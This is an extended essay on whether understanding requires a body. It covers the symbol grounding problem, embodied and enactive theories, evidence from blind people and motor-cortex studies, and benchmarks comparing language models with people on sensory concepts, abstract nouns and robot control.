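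Harnad proposed that these first words get their meaning from the senses. A system starts by forming copies of what reaches its sensors, such as the many shapes that horses cast on a retina. Comparing the copies lets it tell two horses apart, but not yet pick out horses as a kind, because their shapes shade into those of mules and donkeys. So it learns which features reliably separate horses from everything it might confuse with them, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Then it can combine names. If it has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way,

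zebra = horse & stripes

gives it a word for an animal it has never seen, and it could recognise a zebra at first sight.

To learn the features, Harnad suggested training a neural network on named examples, much like the image classifier with its "class 949" for strawberries. He would not have credited that classifier with much, since a system that only attaches labels has "an inert taxonomy", and the names must enter into descriptions before they mean anything. His test for success is whether the system can tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols stand for. He doesn't ask for needs, and he allows that a system could pass without having any subjective sense of meaning. (Searle would answer all this as he answered the robot reply.)

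Whether the problem applies to language models is less clear than people often assume. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad, unlike Searle, was considering only symbolic programs. According to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), several authors have since extended the problem to other kinds of representation. This makes sense, because a network that has received only words seems able to connect them only to other words, whether it stores them as characters or as lists of numbers. By contrast, the survey *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls the problem ill-posed because it inherits symbolic AI's picture of the mind as a ready-made system of symbols.

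### Thinking as re-enacted perception

For Harnad, the senses give the first symbols their meaning, and other symbols can then get their meaning from those. Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, argued that thought itself always uses the brain's sensory systems. When you see a chair, attention picks out parts of the experience and memory stores them. Later, the brain partly reactivates the areas that were active when you saw the chair, and this re-enactment, which needn't be conscious, is the thought of a chair. Having the concept means being able to run such simulations.

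The account explains some inferences well. If you read that the cup on Anna's desk contains pens, you know that they stand more or less upright and lean against the rim, and that in a drawer they would lie flat. A simulation of the scene would show this, while a list of facts about pens would have to include a good deal of geometry. Barsalou also cites findings that damage to the visual system disrupts people's thinking about things they know mainly by sight, such as birds.

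Colour words suit this view best. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes asking students what "red" means. They mention wavelengths or cells in the eye, but children learn the word from seeing red things, without knowing any of that. Abstract words are much harder, and Barsalou uses truth as a test case. You hear that there is a balloon above a cloud, simulate the scene, look outside and find that the simulation matches what you see. "True" gets its meaning from experiencing the match, and "false" from experiencing a failure to match. Anger starts from a similar mismatch, between a goal and what actually happens, and adds strong feelings and an urge to do something about it.

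This account of truth requires introspection as well as the external senses. You have to notice your own simulation and how well it fits, and Barsalou accepts that a perceptual theory couldn't represent abstract concepts without introspection. Counting introspection as perception stretches the term a long way, and a machine could arguably compare its predictions with its inputs without having much of a body. Barsalou also grants that showing how people could represent truth this way doesn't show that they do. According to Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the current consensus is that people use both perceptual and non-perceptual representations, and for mathematics the evidence strongly favours the non-perceptual kind.

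Barsalou allowed that a computer could have concepts. A machine with cameras could store parts of what they register and replay them in order to think, though its concepts wouldn't be human ones, because its devices aren't human senses. An ordinary neural network may not qualify, even if it takes in pictures. Its weights start at random values, so two networks can end up with quite different codes for the same picture, which makes the code as arbitrary as a word. To avoid this, a network would have to use the same representations to perceive and to think.

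### Acting on things and having something at stake

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that perception partly consists of action, and rejected the idea that it delivers a picture of a ready-made world. They called their view enactive. They drew on an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark and let them see only while in an apparatus. In it, one kitten walked about in a harness that pulled a basket carrying another kitten, so both saw much the same things. When the kittens were released after a few weeks, those that had walked behaved normally, but those that had ridden bumped into objects and fell over edges.

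Contact with the world was not enough for the kittens that only rode. Action is supposed to supply knowledge of how things change when you do something, which is close to what you need to answer the what-if questions that Woodward used to characterise explanation. The kittens are good evidence that action matters for steering by sight, but much weaker evidence that it matters for understanding prime numbers, which are not physical objects. A system can also act without a body. A language model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is acting on code and adjusting to the results. For understanding code, it meets the condition about as well as a person at a keyboard does.

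Enactivists usually think understanding also requires needs. Varela had earlier worked with Humberto Maturana on autopoiesis, a theory of living things as processes that continually rebuild themselves. A sugar molecule is food only for an organism that must eat to keep going. The neurologist Antonio Damasio made a related point about people in *Descartes' Error* (1994). One of his patients, whose brain damage had dulled his emotions but left his reasoning intact, spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible appointment dates. On this view, needs and emotions make some things matter more than others, and without them deliberation has no particular stopping point.

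Hubert Dreyfus drew on both action and needs in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the best-known philosophical attack on early AI. He argued that people don't exercise everyday skills by applying rules to facts. In an example from his later work with his brother Stuart, a learner driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number, while an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the car and may be unable to state any rule. The brothers also had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, add numbers he heard at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, so he can hardly have been reasoning through each move.

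This was a strong argument against programs like Schank's, but it has less force against neural networks, which also pick up skills without stated rules. The Dreyfus brothers recognised this in the 1980s and made a different argument. Any set of examples can be continued in many ways, as Wittgenstein's example of the pupil shows, and they thought that people agree on the natural way partly because they share bodies, needs and vulnerabilities. On their view, a network would have to share these too to generalise as we do. This is an interesting answer to the problem of plus and quus, but it suggests that systems without our bodies will continue examples differently from us, and language models mostly continue them as we do, at least with words. Where they don't, the brothers could fairly claim to have predicted it. Even then, a system that generalises differently from us might still understand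 some things in its own way.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for natural language understanding), turned the contact condition against language models in particular. They distinguish the form of language, its marks or sounds, from its meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and the intents that people use them to communicate:

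M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs, each consisting of an expression and the intent behind it. One pair might be the words "Open the window!" and the speaker's wish that somebody open it. On their account, understanding means working out the intent from the expression. Because intents concern things outside language, Bender and Koller argue that a system that has seen only expressions cannot learn the intents, however many expressions it sees.

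They imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, sending each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A talked about ropes and nails. A may well be satisfied with this reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

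Bender and Koller tried the same plea on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", a problem they wrongly took to be beyond any model trained purely on text. Within months, GPT-3, which also learned only from text, was adding two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. These models have had a better chance than the octopus, which only overheard two people chatting and had no access to texts such as hiking guides.

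The failed prediction doesn't settle the matter, because the argument makes two claims. The first is that the octopus will eventually make a mistake that exposes it. The second is about what meaning is, and if it is right, even an octopus that performed perfectly would produce the right words without the intents. Bender and Koller link the two by saying that people constantly have new things to communicate, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But a system can also generalise. Defenders of the argument then have to show that what it has learned falls short of meaning, which they can't do from the definition of M alone.

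The octopus thought experiment also gives less support than it seems to for the claim that understanding requires a body. Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from programs paired with tests that specify their correct output. Neither requires the model to have a body. The octopus had only text to learn from, unlike chatbots that are also trained on pictures or rewarded for correct answers.

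The evidence about children in the same paper suggests that a learner may need interaction with other people more than sensory experience. Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German from it, and infants who were learning English picked up Mandarin speech sounds from a person in the room but not from television or radio. Television offers plenty of sights to go with the words, but it lacks a partner who notices what the child is attending to.

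### Whether understanding has to be felt

Some philosophers hold that grasping something is itself a conscious experience. If so, feeling is part of understanding even in mathematics, where there is nothing to see or touch. Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), compares Jacques, who speaks only French, with Jack, who speaks only English, as they listen to the news in French. Both men hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ, seemingly because Jacques understands. This makes it plausible that understanding has its own kind of experience. It doesn't show that the experience is the understanding, since Jacques can also report what was on the news, and his understanding may consist in abilities like that.

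In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017), David Bourget defends the stronger claim that conscious experience explains better than inference does why some people really grasp what others merely believe. Someone who has never seen colours can believe that ripe tomatoes are red without really grasping it, even if she is an expert on colour vision and can draw more inferences from that belief than most people can.

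A common reply is that feeling you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out step by step how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower afterwards. The philosopher J. D. Trout has argued that in science, too, the satisfying sense of understanding often comes from overconfidence and hindsight.

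This is a good reason not to treat the feeling as evidence, but it doesn't refute Bourget, who can say that those people had confidence without the experience of grasping. He has more trouble with cases where all the abilities are present. A mechanic who is asleep still understands engines. Perhaps that is because she would have the right experiences if she woke up and thought about them, but she would also be able to fix the engine. It is hard to deny that experience adds something to understanding colours, but it is hard to see what a system that felt nothing would lack in understanding a house fire if it had all six abilities Hills lists.

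The feeling condition is also only loosely connected with bodies. If there is an experience of following a proof, a being with no senses might have it, so the condition supports the embodied criterion only if consciousness depends on a living body. There is also no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so anyone who accepts the condition has to leave open whether a machine that passes all the other tests understands anything.

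### A thinker with no senses

In 2023 the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a debate on whether language models need sensory grounding to think and understand. Yann LeCun, Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning argued that they do, against David Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan. Chalmers had set out his case in a lecture that January. He argues against the claim that a system can think only if it has at some time been able to sense. He defines sensing very broadly, to include input from the environment, rich sensory experience and picture-like representation, so his opponents' claim holds if thought requires any one of these.

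The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they don't touch, who would still be aware that he existed. The floating man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers imagines a being that never had any senses and has no mental imagery either. This being, which could be an AI system, thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in this description looks contradictory, and Chalmers holds that what we can conceive in this way is possible unless we find a reason to reject the inference.

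He considers several candidates, but the arguments for them don't show that any is required for all thinking. It is plausible that some concepts, such as red, depend on perception, that others, such as water, depend on causal links with one's surroundings, and that some thinking involves the body or movement, as enactivists hold. To rule out the imagined thinker, one of these claims would have to be true of all thinking, including the thought that two plus two is four.

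This argument can seem too easy, because it asks us to imagine a system that thinks, and Searle would say that he can imagine only one that prints proofs. Thinking might also have a hidden nature that involves the senses, which we would have to discover, as chemists discovered what water is. Chalmers answers that even if we discovered this and had to say that the system was only "schminking", its schminking would still be on a par with our thinking in most ways that matter. He admits that his arguments are far from conclusive, but anyone who says that understanding always requires a body now has to explain what the body contributes to the proof about primes.

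Chalmers also says that the senseless thinker couldn't fully grasp red, loud or painful, or know how to ride a bicycle. It might know the mathematical structure of space without knowing space as we see it. Language would help a great deal, but a being that could only read and write would still resemble Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who has learned all the physical facts about colour in a black-and-white room. The contact condition therefore looks true of some targets but false of understanding in general. Whether it holds for strawberries depends on what T is, since one can understand how the plant fruits without knowing the taste.

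### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that symbols must be connected to something outside them but deny that the connection must be bodily. They use "embodiment" to mean presence in physical space, and "grounding" to mean that symbols get their meaning from things in an external reality that behaves consistently. A computer's file system would count as such a reality, because an agent that deletes a file and then tries to open it gets an error message regardless of what it expected.

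Ma and Narayanan count anything as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict signals, understands causes and learns from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, as language models show, but that the other three do. Motivation and learning require the agent to tell better states from worse, and understanding causes requires it to find out which of its actions changed what. In their view, a digital environment can provide this grounding. They imagine a language model on a server that browses the internet, builds its own tools and has to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It might sell bits of code, compare the returns from several lines of business and expand the most profitable one. A human helper carries out its instructions, for example by getting past websites that block automated visitors.

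Much of this depends on the definition. Nothing on the list mentions a body, so it's unsurprising that nothing on it turns out to need one. When critics object that physical intuition requires a body, Ma and Narayanan reply that this may be so, but intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. That is a fair answer about intelligence but a less helpful one about understanding, because for some targets, such as how a wet rope behaves in your hands, physical intuition is most of what there is to understand. The helper is also a slight problem for their argument, because it gives the agent a body to use when needed.

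The most contentious step concerns needs. Ma and Narayanan treat survival as one very hard, long-running goal, and think a sufficiently complex digital task could take its place. An enactivist would reply that a goal differs from a need, because when the agent misses its target, the person who set it loses money but the agent is no worse off. That seems right, but it better explains why the agent doesn't care about money than why it couldn't understand prices.

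### A text model, an image model and a robot

The conditions give different verdicts on different machines, and the verdicts also depend on the target. For apples, they come out roughly like this:

| Condition | Text-only model | Model also trained on images | Robot that picks apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Only through what people have written | With how apples look | With how apples look and, given touch sensors, how firm they are |
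| Action | None on apples | None on apples | Yes, if it learns from the apples it bruises |
| Needs | None | None | None, unless a low battery counts |
| Feeling | No agreed test | No agreed test | No agreed test |

The entry for the text-only model's contact with apples is the most disputed, because the model may inherit a connection to apples from the people who wrote about them.

The image model receives a picture as a string of numbers, just as it receives a text. Someone could spell out the whole picture as text, and a powerful enough text-only model might process it just as well. It would be odd if a difference in file format gave one model a concept of red and not the other. Perhaps both models have the concept, or neither does. Or perhaps pictures and text play such different parts inside the image model that the format matters. Chalmers leaves the question open, but leans tentatively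 towards saying that both could have the concept.

The robot has the strongest claim to contact and action, but only with apples and similar objects. Adding arms and cameras to a language model does not improve its understanding of elections or prime numbers. The robot's claim to having needs is weaker. It may return to its charger when its battery runs low, but being switched off for a year would not harm it in any way it could be said to mind or suffer from. Those who think understanding depends on contact or action can say that the robot understands apples better than the text-only model does, while those who think it requires needs must say that neither machine understands apples at all, even if the robot has learned from handling thousands of them how hard it can squeeze.

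## Tests of the embodied criterion in people and models

People blind from birth have bodies, needs and feelings, and they act on things, but they have never seen a colour. On a strict version of the contact condition, they can't understand "red", and perhaps not even "glance". In 1690 John Locke wrote of a studious blind man who said he finally knew what scarlet was, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Psychologists have since found that blind people know much more about colour and sight than Locke's story suggests.

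### Colour and looking without sight

In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a young blind girl called Kelli. When they asked her to "look up", she kept her head still and reached upwards, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their faces. When they told her to touch a table but not look at it, she tapped it. When they told her she could look at it, she ran her hands over it. She apparently took "look" to mean exploring a thing with the sense you mainly rely on. By about five she also knew that colour applies to objects but not to ideas.

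Kelli was only one child, but larger studies of adults have found similar results. Marina Bedny and colleagues (2019) asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to judge how similar the verbs in about 2,000 pairs were in meaning. For verbs of seeing, the two groups' judgments were indistinguishable. Both groups distinguished "stare" from "peek" by how long the look lasts. They also agreed about verbs for light, distinguishing a steady "glow" from a "flash".

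Blind and sighted people disagreed more about animals' appearance. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny (2019) had 20 people blind from birth, and two groups of sighted people, order animals by size and height and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups agreed fairly well on everything except colour, though they differed slightly even on size. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) reports that blind and sighted participants both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted participants ranked bears above cows.

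The result for colour is surprising, because sighted people found colour the easiest of these features to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have known colour best. Kim and her colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and how it lives. For example, blind participants judged bats to have the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird.

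Another study by Kim, Bedny and colleagues (2021) found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two bananas to share a colour, and two stop signs, but not two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They could also extend this reasoning to imaginary objects. This is nearly the opposite of what Locke would have expected, which is that a blind person could pick up isolated facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, without understanding colour. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, adds that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green. If understanding is largely a matter of grasping connections, they understand quite a lot about colour, although they are missing some of the facts.

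When blind and sighted people judge things differently, it doesn't always mean that blind people understand less. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared the two groups' judgments of how similar various living things are, and found the weakest agreement for birds. But sighted people in industrial societies tend to judge animals by their looks, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and ecology. An ornithologist's judgments might therefore also differ from the average sighted person's, and that wouldn't mean she doesn't understand birds.

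People can also differ in how they use a fact they know. *Haptic Compensation* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately, but didn't use colour when asked to sort the same items into groups.

These findings are strong evidence against the strict contact condition for targets such as the meaning of "peek" or the relations between colours. They don't show that someone could learn these things with no senses, because a blind person can feel a bat's wing or hear a car, and has spent years talking with sighted people about things they can both touch. The findings are also consistent with Harnad's version of the condition, on which a few words need the senses and definitions can supply the rest, and with the claim that someone who has never seen red lacks something that a sighted person has.

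### Action words and the motor cortex

If thinking re-enacts perception and action, as Barsalou holds, then understanding "kick" should involve some of the brain areas that control kicking. Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller (2004) scanned the brains of 14 people while they silently read verbs for actions of the face, arm and leg, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The participants also moved their tongues, fingers and feet. Different parts of the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement, serve different parts of the body. Reading each kind of verb activated areas that were next to or overlapped with those for the matching movement.

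This became one of the most widely cited results in favour of embodiment, but the participants may have understood "kick" first and then imagined kicking. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) separates three possibilities: the motor activity could be necessary for understanding the word, helpful but not necessary, or neither. A scan of healthy readers can't show which is true. The pattern also hasn't always reappeared. When Natasha Postle and colleagues (2008) used more careful anatomical maps of the motor areas, they didn't find that verbs activated the part of the motor cortex that matched their meaning.

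Better evidence comes from interfering with the motor system. In 2005 Pulvermüller and colleagues applied weak magnetic pulses to the motor cortex while people decided whether strings of letters were real words. Pulses over the arm area made people quicker to recognise arm words than leg words, and pulses over the leg area did the reverse. So the motor cortex seems to influence reading these words somewhat. But people can recognise that "kick" is a word without understanding much about kicking, and responding a fraction of a second slower doesn't mean they failed to understand it.

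Another experiment, by Zubaida Shebani and Pulvermüller (2013), had 15 people memorise short lists of verbs while moving their hands or feet in a complicated rhythm. Moving the hands seemed to disrupt memory for arm verbs, and moving the feet, memory for leg verbs. Guillermo Montero-Melis and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with many more people, after publicly committing to an analysis plan, and found good evidence that there was no such effect.

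Brain damage ought to provide the clearest test. If people need the motor system to understand action words, those with damaged motor systems should understand them less well. Thomas Bak and colleagues (2001) found that some patients with motor neurone disease and dementia had more trouble with verbs than with nouns. However, the disease had also damaged brain areas important for language, so it is hard to attribute the difficulty to motor damage. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) tested five people born without arms or with severely shortened ones. They recognised and interpreted hand actions as quickly and accurately as other people did, though they could never have performed most of those actions.

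The second of the three possibilities fits best. The motor system may help people process some action words faster, but they can still understand the words without it. Markus Ostarek and Roberto Bottini similarly argue in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* that studies of blindness and brain damage are more informative than scans, because only those studies show what happens when a supposed ingredient of understanding is missing.

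### Asking models how a flower feels

A language model that learns only from text lacks far more sensory experience than a blind person does. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) tested whether such models still capture how colours relate to one another. They compared the distances between the models' activations for colour words with the distances between the colours themselves, on a scale designed to match human vision. The two sets of distances corresponded significantly, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. The models had never received an image, so the way people write about colours must carry some of the structure of how colours look.

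Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had four models from OpenAI and Google rate 4,442 words, and compared the results with two existing collections of human ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. Seven of the scales, including how pleasant, how exciting and how easy to picture a word is, didn't ask about any particular sense or movement. Six asked how far people experience the thing through a given sense, including the sense of what is going on inside one's own body. Five asked how far they experience it by moving a given part of the body, such as the legs or torso.

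The measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 when the model puts the words in the same order as people do and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, an earlier version of the study, gave these medians for the two OpenAI models:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Scales not tied to a sense or movement | 0.64 | 0.77 |
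| Sensory and motor scales | 0.35 | 0.57 |

On pleasantness both models scored 0.90 or more. On experience through the feet and legs, GPT-3.5 scored 0.38 and GPT-4 0.58.

Because people also disagree with each other, the 2025 study tested whether each of the four models resembled an individual person less than people resemble one another. It found no detectable shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales, and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. All six sensory and motor comparisons without a detectable shortfall involved GPT-4.

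When the researchers asked the models how far they experienced a word through a sense or movement, the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked how far "human beings" experience it instead. A person can answer that question from her own experience, but a model has to predict what people would say. A low score therefore means that the model has less information about human experience of that kind, which is not a direct measure of whether it understands the word. Someone could be quite wrong about how much people use their torsos in dealing with flowers and still understand what a flower is.

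Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the especially poor results on movement. Motor concepts may depend more on having a body, or people may write about movement less. The second is plausible, since people rarely write down which parts of the body they use to pick a flower. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that training a model further on some of the human ratings substantially improved its other ratings. This makes the first explanation less compelling. A model gets no experience of smelling or kicking from a list of numbers, so at least some of what the models lacked was information they can get without such experience.

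### What comes to mind for "justice"

Rating words on a preset scale is rather artificial. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) used a more open task and more recent models. They asked 21 language models to list four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, repeating an experiment that Harpaintner and colleagues carried out with people in 2018. Abstract words are a hard case for theories like Barsalou's, which trace the meaning of such words to remembered sights, actions, feelings and social interactions.

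Another model, after checks against human coders, sorted each answer into one of four categories. It could be about the senses and movement, about emotions and other internal states, about social life, or a mere verbal association. For "justice", a courtroom would be something one can see, while "law" might be just a related word. The researchers then calculated what share of the answers for each noun fell into each category. They correlated the models' shares with people's across all the nouns, one category at a time, and averaged the four results:

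mean r = ¼ (r_sensorimotor + r_internal + r_social + r_verbal)

This is a stricter test than comparing totals. Suppose people mention feelings often for "panic" and hardly ever for "theory". A model that mentioned feelings equally often for both words could still match the total, but it would mention them too rarely for "panic" and too often for "theory".

The best model had a mean correlation with people of about 0.38, while the researchers estimated that two separate groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same as Claude. The models gave far more verbal associations than people did and mentioned internal states much less. They resembled each other more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people than smaller ones.

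A second listing experiment used 235 abstract words, different categories and answers from different people, and came out much the same. But when the researchers had the models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion, colour or morality, most of the gap disappeared:

| Task | Best model | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties, 293 nouns | about 0.38 | about 0.97 |
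| Listing properties, 235 words | about 0.37 | about 0.92 |
| Rating on given scales, 751 nouns | about 0.76 | about 0.87 |

Models did better at the rating task than at the first listing task, and easier words don't explain the difference. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing. Larger models outperformed smaller ones at rating but not at listing. In two small models, Chlapanis and colleagues found internal features that tracked several of the rating scales.

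A model that rates "grief" as highly emotional has the information that grief is emotional, even though it doesn't include this in the listing task as people do. The models' odd lists therefore don't come from simple ignorance, and an omission from a list is weak evidence that a system lacks knowledge it produces on request.

Defenders of the embodied criterion can reasonably answer that the lists are the better test. On their view, feelings and remembered scenes come up unprompted when a person thinks of grief because they are part of the concept. A model that produces them only when asked could be reporting what it has read about people. This is a good reason to take the gap seriously as a difference in how concepts work, but a weaker reason to say that the models don't understand grief. The blind people who knew the colours of fruit but didn't use them to sort it showed a similar pattern,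 and they presumably understood fruit.

The ceiling of 0.97 can also mislead, because it describes how well one group's average answers would match another's. An individual's lists would match the average less closely, and an eccentric person might score well below 0.97 without any trouble understanding abstract nouns. The models' distance from people is still too consistent to dismiss as eccentricity. It doesn't come from the automatic sorting either, since the average correlation moved by only 0.014 when two of the researchers sorted three models' answers by hand.

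Whether the gap comes from having no body is much less certain. Models that had only been pretrained were moderately closer to people than models that had also been trained as assistants. Neither kind has a body, so the difference between them must have another source. Perhaps assistants learn to answer a question about "justice" in the style of a reference book. But the pretrained models showed the same general pattern, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the two training stages.

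In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Ellie Pavlick, who spoke in the New York debate, treats experiments of this kind as comparisons between models of the human mind. If grounded and ungrounded representations differ, they can't be equally good models of how people think, and new human data should eventually decide between them. It is sensible to use *The Grounding Gap* this way, as evidence against language models as copies of human thought. But a system could fail as a copy of human thought and still understand something in its own way, as Block's intelligent Martians would.

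### Whether pictures help

If missing sensory contact explains the models' weaknesses, training on images should help, particularly with what things look like. Xu and colleagues found some sign of this when they compared GPT-3.5, which had learned from text alone, with GPT-4, which had learned from images as well. Agreement with people on how easy a word is to picture rose from 0.26 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and agreement on how much people experience things by sight rose from 0.27 to 0.76. Scales more closely connected with vision improved more. The strength of that connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on each scale, and about 26% in a similar comparison between two Google models.

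But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, most of them undisclosed. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with other senses in place of vision, and found weaker patterns. A general improvement is therefore a less likely explanation, but it would be better to compare two models that differ only in their image training.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, came closer to such a comparison. The 30 models they tested included several pairs in which developers had built an image-trained model on top of a text-only one. The first of their two tests, SensoryVec, has 349 sets of three adjectives, such as "small", "little" and "big", and checks whether a model's internal vector for the first word is closer to its synonym than to its opposite. Guessing would give 50%. Image-trained models did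 no better overall than their text-only partners, and BERT, a text-only model from 2018, had the highest score, 72%.

SensoryVec probably measures how models store words more than what they know. "Small" and "big" appear in very similar sentences, so a network that predicts text is likely to store them close together. Models much newer than BERT scored lower, though they would rarely confuse the two words in conversation.

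The other test, PerceptualQA, has 1,400 questions, each with four possible answers. One asks which of four fruits has the roughest skin (the pineapple), and another asks whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back (higher). People got 86% right, while the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69%. Across four pairs of models, training on images raised the score by an average of only 2.3 percentage points.

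These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Nearly all of them did worse on visual questions than on questions about sound, touch, taste or smell. Llama 3.2 3B, a small text-only model, got 71% of the non-visual questions right and 38% of the visual ones. If the models failed because they lacked the relevant experience, they should have done worst on taste and smell, which none of them had. But the visual questions often require imagining a shape being turned or folded, such as working out which way a 7 faces after a rotation, while many of the others ask for facts that people write down. Yang and colleagues found the models particularly weak on spatial reasoning, and adding pictures to their training did little to fix it.

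The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because one measured agreement with human ratings and the other measured correct answers. Pictures might teach a model which things people experience by sight without teaching it to rotate them. But the more controlled comparison gives little support to the idea that sensory input is what models mainly lack. Receiving images is also fairly passive, like the experience of the kitten that rode in the basket, so an enactivist wouldn't expect it to help much.

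### Language models driving robots

Language models that control robots are the most relevant systems for the action condition. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model attempted ten tasks, including playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, carrying a box to a shelf and watering plants. It got five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It was then tested in ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details.

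OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra was perfect on the piano, the abacus and a task that involved fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got a single item of laundry to stay in the washing machine.

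How much of this the language model does itself depends on how it is connected to the motors. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study for Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tried several arrangements with slightly older models. When the models set the forces at a robot's joints themselves, they mostly failed, and none could get a humanoid to stand up from the floor. When they moved a robot arm's gripper step by step, the best model completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks. They did much better when they gave instructions to a pretrained controller, a separate network that turns commands such as "go forward" into coordinated movements. In that arrangement, the controller could be said to have the bodily skill, while the language model only tells it where to go. People don't consciously direct their leg muscles either, and we don't usually say that this stops them understanding where they are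 walking.

The models could also adjust to what happened, which the action condition requires and a mere remote control cannot do. One test was a new pinball-like game in which the player has to keep a ball in the air. Most of the models did about equally well on their first attempts, but newer models improved much more on later tries. They were learning from the results of their actions, at least within the session.

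What a model lacks is sometimes easy to describe. Wallstreetcn's *Upset at RoboColiseum* (2026, in Chinese) describes another set of simulated tests, in which a model recognised a pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The report concludes that such models lack physical common sense. That may be so, but one sentence supplied what this model was missing, which we wouldn't expect if only a body could give that knowledge. The dishwasher and the laundry may be different, since soft cloth and slippery plates require fine adjustments that are hard to describe.

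Relying heavily on those failures would be risky. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best systems made no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then improved sharply over the next three months. General-purpose language models now rank first and second in Playground's index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for robots, although most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

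Experience with a body doesn't guarantee flexible skill either. Most dedicated robot controllers learn from recordings of robots in action, so their training involves physical contact and movement from the start. Yet *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that their success rate can fall from 95% to below 30% when the surroundings change modestly. The paper suggests that one reason is a shortage of robot data, of which there is at least ten thousand times less than there is text on the internet.

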